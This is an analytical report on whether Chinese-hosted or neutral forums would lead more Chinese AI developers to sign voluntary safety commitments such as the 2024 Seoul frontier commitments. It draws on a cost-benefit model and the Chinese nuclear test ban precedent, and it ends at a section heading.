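# Chinese-hosted and neutral forums for AI safety commitments

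## The claim about forums, and who convenes Chinese AI firms

A safety commitment is a public, usually voluntary promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer about how it will test, secure, disclose or withhold its models. Developers usually make these promises as a group and on the same day, at summits, through industry associations or at a government's invitation. The best-known international text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models at the time), came out of a summit that South Korea and Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. China has its own venues, the largest of which is the World AI Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai with the central government's backing. In late 2024, a Chinese industry alliance gathered a separate pledge from Chinese companies.

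Only one Chinese developer signed at Seoul, and some argue that the venue was part of the reason. They think Chinese firms would accept safety commitments more readily in a Chinese-hosted forum, meaning one convened by a Chinese government body, institute or industry association, whoever attends. They also think a neutral forum, meaning one not convened by China, the United States or a close US ally, would do better than a Western one. The usual candidates for a neutral host are United Nations bodies, Switzerland and Singapore.

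The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the same text would win more Chinese signatures in Shanghai or Geneva than in London or Washington. In the weak form, the forum matters only when firms already find the content acceptable, so a congenial venue can lead a willing firm to sign but cannot make it accept a duty it would refuse anywhere. If the strong form is right, moving to Shanghai should gain signatures even for a demanding commitment, whereas under the weak form the gain shrinks to nothing as the commitment becomes more demanding.

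No one has offered Chinese firms an identical text in both kinds of forum, so the closest thing to a test is a comparison of two similar texts. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the Chinese industry pledge and the Seoul text use similar language. Both commit signatories to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, in order to find severe threats), openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal structures for security. Yet only one Chinese firm, the Beijing developer Zhipu, had signed at Seoul. This supports the strong claim less than it seems to, because the firms that signed the Chinese pledge plainly found its content acceptable, and the weak claim also allows the venue to matter when the content is acceptable. Chinese firms may also find it harder to refuse a state-affiliated body at home than a foreign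 government, so the difference may partly reflect pressure rather than comfort with the venue.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made a related argument about states in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the July 2026 Shanghai conference. She wrote that Beijing is betting that developing countries, wary of institutions they did not build, will prefer a body based in Shanghai, in this case the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). She called the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts, but said she would need to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed in it. Firms may not behave as governments do, because they have customers and regulators to consider.

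### What a developer promises, and who does what in a forum

The Seoul text is fairly typical of these commitments. Its signatories mainly commit to publishing a safety framework, a document in which the developer names severe risks, sets thresholds for them and says what it will do when a model reaches one. Tech Monitor, reporting on the opening of the summit, described the strictest clause, under which a firm that cannot mitigate a product's risks ends research and development on it. For example, a developer might set its threshold at a model that gives an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. If its next model crosses that threshold and safeguards fail, the developer has promised to stop developing it.

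How much this binds developers depends on who sets the threshold, and under the Seoul text, developers set their own. In the same Tech Monitor article, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report published ahead of the summit, welcomed the commitments and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

"Forum" can sound like a single thing, a city or a flag, but it covers several jobs that different parties can hold:

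- The convener calls the parties together and decides what they will discuss.
- The host provides the place and the ceremony.
- The drafter writes the wording.
- The signatory takes on the duty.
- The keeper of the text publishes it, maintains the list of names and admits latecomers.
- The checker compares what signatories promised with what they did.

South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit, and The Hindu noted that the commitments were announced in a British government statement. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and records that it was announced on behalf of both governments. It is less clear who drafted it. AGORA classifies the document as proposed by a private company, but no second editor had yet checked the entry. Britain kept the record of the commitments. When two more Chinese firms,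 MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, the news became public through an update to a British government document (MLex, 2025). The text did not assign any outside body to check compliance.

A Chinese firm that signed "in Seoul" therefore put its name on a list in London. Someone who wants a more acceptable forum has to say which of these jobs, such as hosting, drafting or checking, should move. Changing the host is easy and visible. Moving the drafting or the checking changes what the signatories promise, so the comparison is no longer between two venues for the same text.

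### The developers

Eight Chinese developers matter most here, and by December 2026 five of them were listed companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are large internet groups that have been listed in Hong Kong for years. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.AI abroad, and MiniMax listed there in January 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a Chinese column on the listing race, reports that Zhipu relies mainly on private installations for government bodies and enterprises, while MiniMax relies on overseas markets and consumers. Both signed the Seoul text, so a wish to please foreign customers cannot fully explain why companies signed it. The same column reports that 01.AI, the third Chinese signatory, has since stopped competing to build general-purpose models.

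Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, is private. It filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September 2026 after having to dissolve its offshore corporate structure to gain regulatory approval, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026). Its investors include the state-owned operator China Mobile. StepFun, also private, builds its models into phones and cars and had support from an investment company owned by the Shanghai government. It halted its own listing plan after the anti-corruption watchdog opened an investigation into the city's Communist Party chief, Chen Jining, in November 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026). The article adds that Reuters had not established wrongdoing by any of the companies it named.

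DeepSeek's position has changed the most. Until 2026 it was funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng, and refused outside capital. In June it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Almost all investors had to enter through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the exception was the state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and has voting rights. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that a second round in October, of nearly $16 billion, brought in some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek is therefore partly state-owned, though it is private in the sense that it has no listed shares.

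A count of signatories can miss ownership ties between the firms. Tencent has invested in Zhipu, Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek, and Alibaba in Zhipu and Moonshot, so a large firm that did not sign may still have a stake in one that did. The state is also increasingly a shareholder as well as a regulator. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that central and local governments both want equity in start-ups, and that founders with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can count against them there.

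### The convening bodies

WAIC is mainly a host, combining a trade fair with a political forum. Xi Jinping gave the keynote in person for the first time at its ninth edition, in July 2026.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state-affiliated think tank that also tests models. It runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which gathered the Chinese companies' pledge, so CAICT has come closer than any other body to convening Chinese developers for a commitment of their own.

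The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutes, including CAICT, that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function is to represent China abroad and that it shows few signs of taking on model testing at home. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. They launched it on the sidelines of the February 2025 Paris summit, although China has traditionally preferred to discuss such matters at the United Nations.

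Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member of that network, is a government-supported research institute that trains its own large models and has built OpenCompass, a widely used system for evaluating other developers' models. It would be the natural choice to check compliance with a Chinese-hosted commitment. But Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, points out in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the laboratory competes with the firms it would examine, and that there is little public evidence it can legally demand access to their models before release.

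Unlike the others, the Cyberspace Administration of China is a regulator with authority over online content, so firms answer to it whether or not they sign anything. During the 2026 conference season it also issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), with a section on respect for diverse governance models.

### Whether a firm needs permission to sign

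No publicly known rule requires a Chinese company to seek approval before it signs a foreign voluntary pledge. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at a summit where ten countries and the European Union also agreed to build a network of safety institutes. Chinese officials took part in the summit, but China did not join the network agreement, as DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) pointed out. A Chinese firm could evidently make commitments at the summit even though its government did not join the agreement between states. Zhipu's signature doesn't show whether it asked anyone first. It may have been enough that the Chinese officials there did not object.

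Since then the state has tightened its control over the firms' dealings with foreigners. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States. By May 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, people on strategically important projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad. In September, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Firms can sign commitments without travelling, and MiniMax joined the Seoul list through a document update. But a founder who needs permission to attend a ceremony in London in effect has to tell the authorities about it first.

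Export rules bear more directly on the content of a commitment. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad (ChinaTechNews staff, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). If the rules take effect in this form, a promise to let a foreign institute test a model through an API would probably raise no export question. A promise to give the institute a copy to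 run on its own machines might need a licence, so the government would have a say in it wherever the firm signed.

A firm's 2024 signature is therefore a poor guide to what it could sign in late 2026. Informal consent probably matters more now than it did then, and Chinese-hosted forums have a practical advantage because an invitation from a Chinese official body already implies that consent.

### One word for safety and security

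Chinese and Western signatories to the same text may not be committing to the same things, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In Chinese AI policy it has mostly referred to public order, social stability and control over content. Western debate about AI safety has focused more on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and on loss of control, where people can no longer steer or stop an AI system.

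The difference shows up in testing. Singer and colleagues describe evaluations at CnAISDA's member institutes that range from checking for outputs the government considers harmful to China's image to checking whether a model will advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. If a clause required developers to test every new model for *anquan* risks before release, a firm could run thousands of politically sensitive prompts and truthfully report that it had complied. A British reader of the English version would assume that the firm had tested for weapons risks.

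Translation can also shift emphasis. CnAISDA's Chinese name translates literally as a research network for AI "development and *anquan*", while its English name puts safety before development.

By WAIC 2026 the usage was changing. In his keynote, Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控), and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's collection that this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group observed that leaders had previously tended to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Triolo reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked on the sidelines of the conference that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me".

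Arcesati was more careful, and thought it unclear from the speech whether China's leaders worry about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) in the way the international safety community does. "Controllability" is an old term in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference as Triolo and wrote in the same publication, was less optimistic. His contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and information control, and the developers he met treated it as a compliance matter. He expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress, and thought joint work against malicious users in the cyber, biological and chemical fields was more likely to succeed.

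The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different groups. Triolo's evidence comes largely from researchers and evaluators, among whom the change does seem real. Graylin's comes from regulators and companies, and it counts for more on the question of forums because companies sign commitments and regulators can make signing easy or awkward. His evidence also favours the weak claim. He thought the choice of risk was what would move Chinese counterparts, so an *anquan* clause on loss of control might fare poorly even in Shanghai.

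## How forum, equal obligations and face could change a firm's decision to sign

If Graylin is right that the choice of risk is what moves Chinese counterparts, the venue is at most one of several things a firm weighs. A simple rule helps to keep them apart. A firm signs a safety commitment when

G > C + qD + P + F

G is the gains from signing: customers who want assurances, goodwill from regulators, some influence over later rules, and not being known as the firm that refused. C is the cost of compliance, including staff, computing time and delayed releases. The term qD is the expected loss from rivals breaking the promise, where q is the chance that they break it and D is the business the firm would then lose, for instance because it held a model back for testing while a competitor released one. P is political risk at home, the danger that Chinese officials or the Chinese public will hold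 the signature against the firm. F is the face cost, the public standing a firm loses when it appears to yield to a rival's terms.

Nobody can measure most of these terms, and executives presumably don't add them up. The rule is still useful because the three inducements affect different terms, sometimes in opposite directions.

| Term | Moving to a Chinese-hosted forum | Equal obligations | Design that protects face |
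|---|---|---|---|
| Gains (G) | May fall if foreign customers don't recognise the forum | Little change | Little change |
| Compliance cost (C) | Falls only if the drafting or checking moves too | Falls for the side that carried more than its share | No change |
| Loss if rivals do not comply (qD) | Rises if Western developers stay away | Falls if the duties also bind rivals in practice | No change |
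| Political risk at home (P) | Falls | Falls somewhat | Falls somewhat |
| Face cost (F) | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A government contract or better access to chips in return for a signature would add to G. Such rewards may work well, but they are a separate incentive, so a firm's signature is not evidence that the forum mattered if the firm signed to win a contract.

### A say in the drafting, and a way out

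Forum shopping means choosing among several venues that could handle the same matter. Much of the research concerns trade, where a government with a complaint can often file it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), file it under a regional agreement, or not file at all. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argued that governments consider where a precedent will be useful later as well as which venue is most likely to rule for them, and that some prefer a ruling that binds only a few of their trading partners. An AI developer has a similar reason to care where it signs. British or European regulators could treat a promise made at Seoul as the baseline for later rules, and Chinese ministries could do the same with a promise made to a Chinese industry alliance. A firm that expects to have more influence over the ministries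 may prefer to make its promise at home, even if the wording is the same.

Alter and Raustiala (2018) explain why such venues multiply in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*. Rising powers often find it easier to build an institution than to reform one that gives older powers special roles, and groups that feel unheard create forums where they can be heard. Their example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded as a counterweight to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Although the United States tried to undermine it, the bank pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year.

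A firm that helps draft a commitment can remove a clause it could not meet, which could lower C, and present the result as its own text, which could lower F. But firms don't need to help with the drafting in order to sign, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list nine months after the text was finished.

Governments may value taking part in a forum whatever the agreed text contains. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that concern about AI risks probably mattered less. If so, Chinese officials may be content with a forum that gives them a prominent role and a text that requires little, and firms would have no reason to object.

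Having several forums also makes it easier to avoid an obligation. Alter and Raustiala stress that no international institution ranks clearly above the others. When a commitment becomes inconvenient, a government can turn to a friendlier body and insist that it is meeting its obligations there. A developer could do the same with voluntary pledges. If asked in London why it had not published a safety framework, it could point to a Chinese pledge that required only an internal safety team. Uptake, meaning the number and importance of the firms that sign, would then rise while the commitments constrained those firms less.

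It is less clear who would gain most from this freedom. Alter and Raustiala describe a disagreement among scholars. Some think powerful states benefit because they can send delegations everywhere and threaten to leave. Others think weaker parties gain too, through experts, non-state groups and international officials who learn to work across institutions. Among Chinese AI firms, Alibaba could staff every forum more easily than StepFun.

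### Equal on paper and equal in cost

Formal symmetry means that every signatory accepts the same wording, while effective symmetry means that complying with it is about equally burdensome for each signatory in practice. In AI, the same wording can burden developers very unequally because they have very different amounts of computing power, partly as a result of US export controls on advanced chips.

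Suppose a commitment requires outside testing of every model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The clause names no country, but a developer with plenty of chips might cross the threshold with each major release, while one with few chips might never reach it and could sign without having to submit any models for testing. The first developer would have reason to complain, especially if its competitor used more efficient methods to build an equally capable and dangerous model below the threshold.

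Lowering the threshold to catch both firms can reverse the imbalance. If a round of tests occupies 2,000 chips for a month, a developer with 200,000 chips gives up 1% of its capacity for that month, while one with 20,000 gives up 10% (these numbers are invented). Formal symmetry still holds, but the extra burden has moved from the chip-rich firm to the chip-poor one. In the rule's terms, formal symmetry mostly lowers F, since no one has accepted a lesser status. Effective symmetry lowers C for the firm with the heavier load. It also lowers qD, because a promise that places no burden on a rival gives no assurance about that rival's behaviour. Chinese firms could therefore prefer formal symmetry in public and still refuse to sign because effective symmetry is missing.

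Research on negotiation gives some reason to think that procedure matters separately from terms. Cecilia Albin, a political scientist who studies fairness in international negotiation, distinguishes fair outcomes from fair processes, which include a proper hearing and adequate representation for the parties. She and Daniel Druckman examined a set of trade negotiations and found that fairer procedures tended to go with more effective agreements. Part of this association could run the other way, because parties that already want a deal may treat each other better. These negotiations were also between governments, which normally help write what they sign. A developer that receives a finished text with a deadline has had almost none of the procedure Albin describes, whether the text came from London or Beijing.

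### What a face cost is

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the standard account of face in his 1955 essay *On Face-Work*. He defined face as the positive value people claim for themselves in an encounter through the role others take them to be playing. Face-work is what people do to keep their conduct consistent with that claim, such as avoiding embarrassing subjects and, after a slip, going through a small ritual of apology and acceptance. People usually protect one another's face too, since humiliating someone spoils the encounter for everyone present.

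A convener of safety commitments can also give firms face by listing them alphabetically, calling latecomers founding members or letting a company announce its signature at home first. These gestures don't change what the company has to do after signing. If they raised uptake by themselves, that would be good evidence that face is a separate inducement to sign.

Loss of face may not change a firm's decision, though, if the people who feel it aren't the ones who decide. Foot, reviewing the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's work on China, stresses that it examines how institutions affect the individuals and groups working inside them, rather than whole states. In an AI company, these would be the policy staff who attend conferences and hear the criticism. The founder may never have attended, and could decide without feeling any loss of face.

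Face also matters outside China. Goffman drew mostly on ordinary life in his own society, and Yin's (2017) dissertation on international conflict models status-driven actors of any nationality. Bargaining erodes a hierarchy, so actors who want to establish or keep one lose status simply by negotiating. In the model, they refuse to bargain even when that loss is small compared with the possible gains, because the other side cannot make a credible commitment. The argument fits an established power at least as well as a rising one. An American chief executive who signed a Shanghai text would have to answer for it in Washington, and might refuse a reasonable text for that reason.

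"Face" is also a tempting explanation because it is hard to disprove. An outsider can attribute any Chinese firm's refusal to wounded pride and stop asking whether the clause was expensive or whether the firm believed its competitors would comply. An outsider who would look for a commercial reason behind an American firm's refusal should also look for one behind a Chinese firm's.

### Why China signed the nuclear test ban

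The most developed argument that standing can change Chinese behaviour concerns the state's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions and is a much heavier commitment than a firm's AI safety pledge. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, negotiations ran from January 1994 to August 1996, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the text by 158 votes to 3, with India voting against. China signed on 24 September 1996, directly after the United States, the host country.

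Johnston's *Social States* asks why China would cooperate in international security institutions when doing so did not serve its material power. He answers with socialisation, which he divides into three processes: mimicking others, social influence and persuasion. Social influence means responding to a group's approval or disapproval without necessarily changing one's beliefs, and Johnston uses it to explain why China signed the nuclear test ban treaty. A state can want standing because it brings material rewards, because it makes others readier to cooperate later, or because the state values standing for its own sake. Only in the last case is the desire for face fully separate from reward.

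Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, explains how this worked inside the Chinese government. The treaty went against the army's interests, because the army wanted to complete its nuclear programme. Diplomats looked for compromises that would preserve China's image as a responsible great power and avoid condemnation, especially after non-Western states criticised its tests between 1993 and 1996. Johnston drew on more than 120 interviews with Chinese and foreign practitioners. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that the interviews were anonymous and that the secrecy around Chinese security policy made such research difficult. Johnston also looked for payments or sanctions that might have secured China's agreement. Some governments offered side payments in the cases he studied, but he did not think they explained why China joined.

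Some of the criticism came from non-Western countries, which matters for the argument about forums. The talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where China faced states whose good opinion it wanted and could not dismiss the pressure as purely American. Concern for face therefore pushed China towards signing, because it would also have lost standing by refusing. The decision rule includes this in G, as the blame a signatory avoids. A neutral forum with a wide membership might be harder to refuse than a British one, and possibly harder than a Chinese-hosted one where few foreigners were watching.

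China also had a real share in the drafting. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), recounts that China submitted many working papers and joined weekly consultations among the five recognised nuclear powers. China was not entirely satisfied with the final text but judged it "in general balanced". The author was a Chinese senior colonel who, according to the biographical note in Zou (1999), had represented China at international meetings on non-proliferation. Her account is therefore well informed, though close to the official one.

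A good rival explanation is that China may have signed because it no longer needed to test as much. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, records that China tested on 15 May 1995, less than three days after states had extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. According to Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999), China tested about twice a year until July 1996, despite international condemnation. *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests* (Poole, 1996) reported that Beijing declared a moratorium hours after its final test, while negotiators in Geneva were still looking for a text that India and China would accept.

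Those last tests appear to have been valuable. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites a Chinese weapons designer who called a 1996 test "a great spanning leap" because it made smaller warheads possible. A commentator in The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) assumed that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it suspend testing. The article also mentions two other theories from the time, foreign pressure and Japan's moves to suspend part of its aid. In China Daily (2014), a former Chinese negotiator recalled that the United States "exerted great pressure" on China. The CISAC report adds that China wanted a peaceful environment for economic development.

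The test ban also shows that equal obligations can have unequal effects. Everyone accepted the same prohibition, but *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (1997) found that China had conducted few tests compared with the other nuclear powers. A state that had learned less from testing gave up more by stopping. China reduced that disadvantage by testing until July 1996, before it signed.

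The timing favours the material explanation. If criticism alone could have stopped the tests, it would probably have done so before the programme reached a convenient end. But the completion of the tests does not fully explain why China signed. It could have kept its moratorium but, like India, refused to sign the treaty, leaving itself free to resume testing. Concern for standing seems a plausible reason for signing once China had less to lose by it. Ambrosetti doubts that material motives and concern for standing can be clearly separated, since political elites with a good reputation can obtain more resources, and powerful states help to create the disapproval that others feel. With that qualification, the precedent supports the weak claim about forums, that standing tips a decision that is already close.

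China's two firmest demands late in the talks also had little to do with ceremony. According to the CISAC report, China wanted protection against abuse of on-site inspections, and it insisted that every state able to test must join before the treaty took full legal force. It was concerned about intrusive checks and about other states remaining free to test. Chinese AI firms might well hold out for the same things, whatever the venue.

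Signing the treaty also did not ensure that China would ratify it or prevent disputes over its compliance. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, The Independent reported that the Chinese arms control official Sha Zukang had said ratification was "only a matter of time", but China has still not ratified it. In February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* reports that the organisation running the treaty's monitoring network publicly rejected the claim, because its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test. A neutral checker can expose a signatory's violations,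 but it can also protect the signatory from a rival's accusations, and that protection could reduce political risk for a Chinese developer.

Landmines offer a closer comparison between forums. In 1996 China signed revised rules, negotiated under a United Nations convention, that made anti-personnel mines less dangerous to civilians. It then refused to join the Ottawa Convention, which states negotiated outside the usual UN channels with prominent campaigning by non-governmental organisations. Ambrosetti sees this as showing how little pressure such a process can put on a state like China. But the Ottawa Convention also banned the mines outright, while the earlier rules only restricted them, so the refusal can't show whether the forum or the stricter terms mattered.

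### A worked example

Invented numbers make the difference between the strong and weak claims easier to see. Suppose a Chinese developer would gain 10 units from signing either of two pledges, in London or Shanghai. The easier pledge requires it to publish a description of its safety tests. The more demanding pledge requires it to let an outside institute test each major model and to withhold any model that crosses an agreed threshold. Political risk and loss of face each subtract 4 units in London and 1 unit in Shanghai. For now, assume that the same rivals sign in both places.

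| Pledge and forum (invented figures) | Gains | Compliance | Loss if rivals do not comply | Political risk | Face cost | Total cost | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, London | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 | No |
| Cheap, Shanghai | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Costly, London | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 22 | No |
| Costly, Shanghai | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 | No |

Moving to Shanghai saves the firm 6 units in both cases, but only the cheap pledge was within 6 units of acceptance. The firm signs in London if compliance and the expected loss from rivals total less than 2, and in Shanghai if they total less than 8. The forum therefore changes the firm's decision only for pledges with totals between 2 and 8.

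The gain could disappear if Western developers did not come to Shanghai. Take a moderate pledge with a compliance cost of 5. If rivals take part, the expected loss is 1, the total cost in Shanghai is 8 and the firm signs. If they stay away and the expected loss rises to 4, the total is 11 and the firm refuses. If a neutral forum in Geneva kept the rivals in, with a political risk of 2 and a face cost of 1, the total would be 9 and the firm would sign. A Chinese-hosted forum could therefore do worse than a neutral one even though the firm was more comfortable there.

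The example assumes that the loss of face stays the same as duties become more demanding. Someone who holds the strong claim could plausibly reply that a demanding duty from a rival humiliates more than a trivial one, which would make a change of forum more valuable for demanding pledges. The firm would still refuse the pledge in this example, even if political risk and loss of face were zero, because compliance and the loss from rivals come to 14 units, more than the whole gain. To win its signature, the forum would have to bring gains of its own, such as prestige the firm could not get elsewhere.

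### The test, and why the cases only approximate it

The ideal test would vary the forum while holding constant the commitment's content, the state's approval, any rewards and the list of rivals taking part. If Chinese firms signed more often in Shanghai under those conditions, the most likely remaining explanations would be face and a share in the drafting. If the difference vanished once state approval was the same everywhere, that approval would explain it. Repeating the comparison with more demanding texts would separate the strong claim from the weak one.

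Nobody will run that experiment, and the six real cases differ from it in several ways. Content tends to change with the forum because conveners and participants choose the two together. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, describes this pattern in trade, where the hardest disputes tend to go to the WTO and governments settle easier ones elsewhere. If AI conveners likewise take easy promises to one venue and difficult ones to another, anyone comparing signatures will attribute an effect of the content to the venue.

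State approval is even harder to hold constant, because in a Chinese-hosted forum it comes with the invitation, and P falls for reasons unrelated to standing. Neutral forums help somewhat, because Beijing approves of the United Nations without controlling it. *The Social Context of International Institutions* (Davis 2024) reviews a growing body of work in which cooperation depends on the relations among states as well as on the design of an agreement. If that is right, an analyst can't fully separate a forum from its members' geopolitical ties, even in principle.

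The state's tighter control over firms' foreign dealings also makes signatures from 2024 hard to compare with those from 2026. Because shareholdings link several of the eight main developers, their decisions are not eight independent observations. Refusals are hard to observe because conveners announce who signed but seldom publish whom they invited, so a firm that declined looks the same in the record as one that was never invited. Conveners may also invite only firms they expect to accept.

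The most informative evidence will therefore come from a single firm that was asked to sign two similar texts in different forums within a short time. If the firm declined the foreign text and signed the domestic one, that would be evidence of a forum effect, provided the domestic text wasn't less demanding and refusing it wasn't riskier. If a firm signed a foreign text when no domestic equivalent existed, that would be evidence against the idea that a Chinese host is necessary. What firms did after signing matters too. A pledge that didn't change a developer's conduct probably had a low C, and the weak claim predicts high uptake for such a pledge. Interviews like those Johnston conducted with arms control officials would help more than further counts of signatures, since they could show whether decision-makers thought about standing at all.

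## The Seoul commitments of 2024: Chinese firms in a British and Korean forum

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 was the second in a series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Both hosts, Britain and South Korea, are close allies of the United States, so the forum was neither Chinese-hosted nor neutral. Zhipu was still one of the first sixteen signatories, which counts against the view that Chinese firms sign only at home.

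### How the text came about

Western companies began publishing safety frameworks before governments asked for them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*), and OpenAI adopted its own later that year.

Accounts of who wrote the text differ slightly. The UK government's press release for the opening day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes two of them. The Korean science minister credited global AI companies working with the two governments, while Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, credited the governments. Officials probably took up what a few companies were already doing and persuaded others to promise the same.

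Zhipu had no safety framework when it signed, so it had to write one within about nine months. The same commitments required less new work from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks. Amazon and Meta also had to start from nothing, so the difference in workload did not divide Chinese firms from Western ones.

Chinese developers seem to have joined the process late. Singer (2025) reports in the Carnegie commentary *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies in the lead-up to the summit, having realised that a text without the world's second AI power would be of limited use. He does not name the companies. An approach at that stage probably left little room to change the wording, so Zhipu is unlikely to have signed because it had a share in the drafting.

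### What the signatories promised

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, which cover managing risk, internal accountability and openness to outsiders. AGORA holds a copy of the full text. The first heading contains most of the substance, and its paragraphs build on one another:

1. The developer assesses the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
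2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It also monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security for unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run it).
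4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk, after safeguards, is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The fourth step still allows a developer to sell a model with a dangerous capability if the developer concludes that its safeguards work. The developer also chose the threshold, so it makes both of the judgements that determine whether it must halt.

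The signatories were to publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France was due to host in early 2025. They also affirmed current good practices, including red-teaming and openness, which the Chinese pledge also contains, protection against insider theft, and tools for identifying AI-generated images and sound. These practices are less demanding than the thresholds, and many developers could say they were already doing some of them.

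The text gives developers several ways to limit their obligations. A developer may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public when disclosure would do more harm than good. The final paragraph requires signatories to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, "if at all", so a firm could comply by stating that none do. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify, although it would still have promised to publish a framework.

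#### The role of home governments

The commitments were probably easier for a Chinese firm to sign because they give specific roles only to "home governments", meaning the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. Home governments may help to define thresholds and may evaluate models. They, or a body they appoint, may also receive details too sensitive to publish. The thresholds should align with international agreements to which the home government is a party. The final paragraph mentions governments in general, but there developers commit only to explaining whether and how outsiders are involved.

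Because Zhipu's home government is China's, the firm could sign in Seoul without agreeing to show anything confidential to British or American officials. The same clause protected American firms from Chinese officials. In the terms of the decision rule, this lowers political risk at home without changing the compliance cost much. It also spares a Chinese firm the appearance of submitting to foreign inspection, which suggests that careful drafting can provide some of the benefits people expect from a change of venue.

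Under this arrangement, two governments could help set very different thresholds for the same danger, and no outside body would reconcile them. Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher whom the UK government quoted in support of the commitments, said at the time that thresholds needed to be interoperable across companies and countries, but the text leaves that to the developers.

### Who signed, and what might explain it

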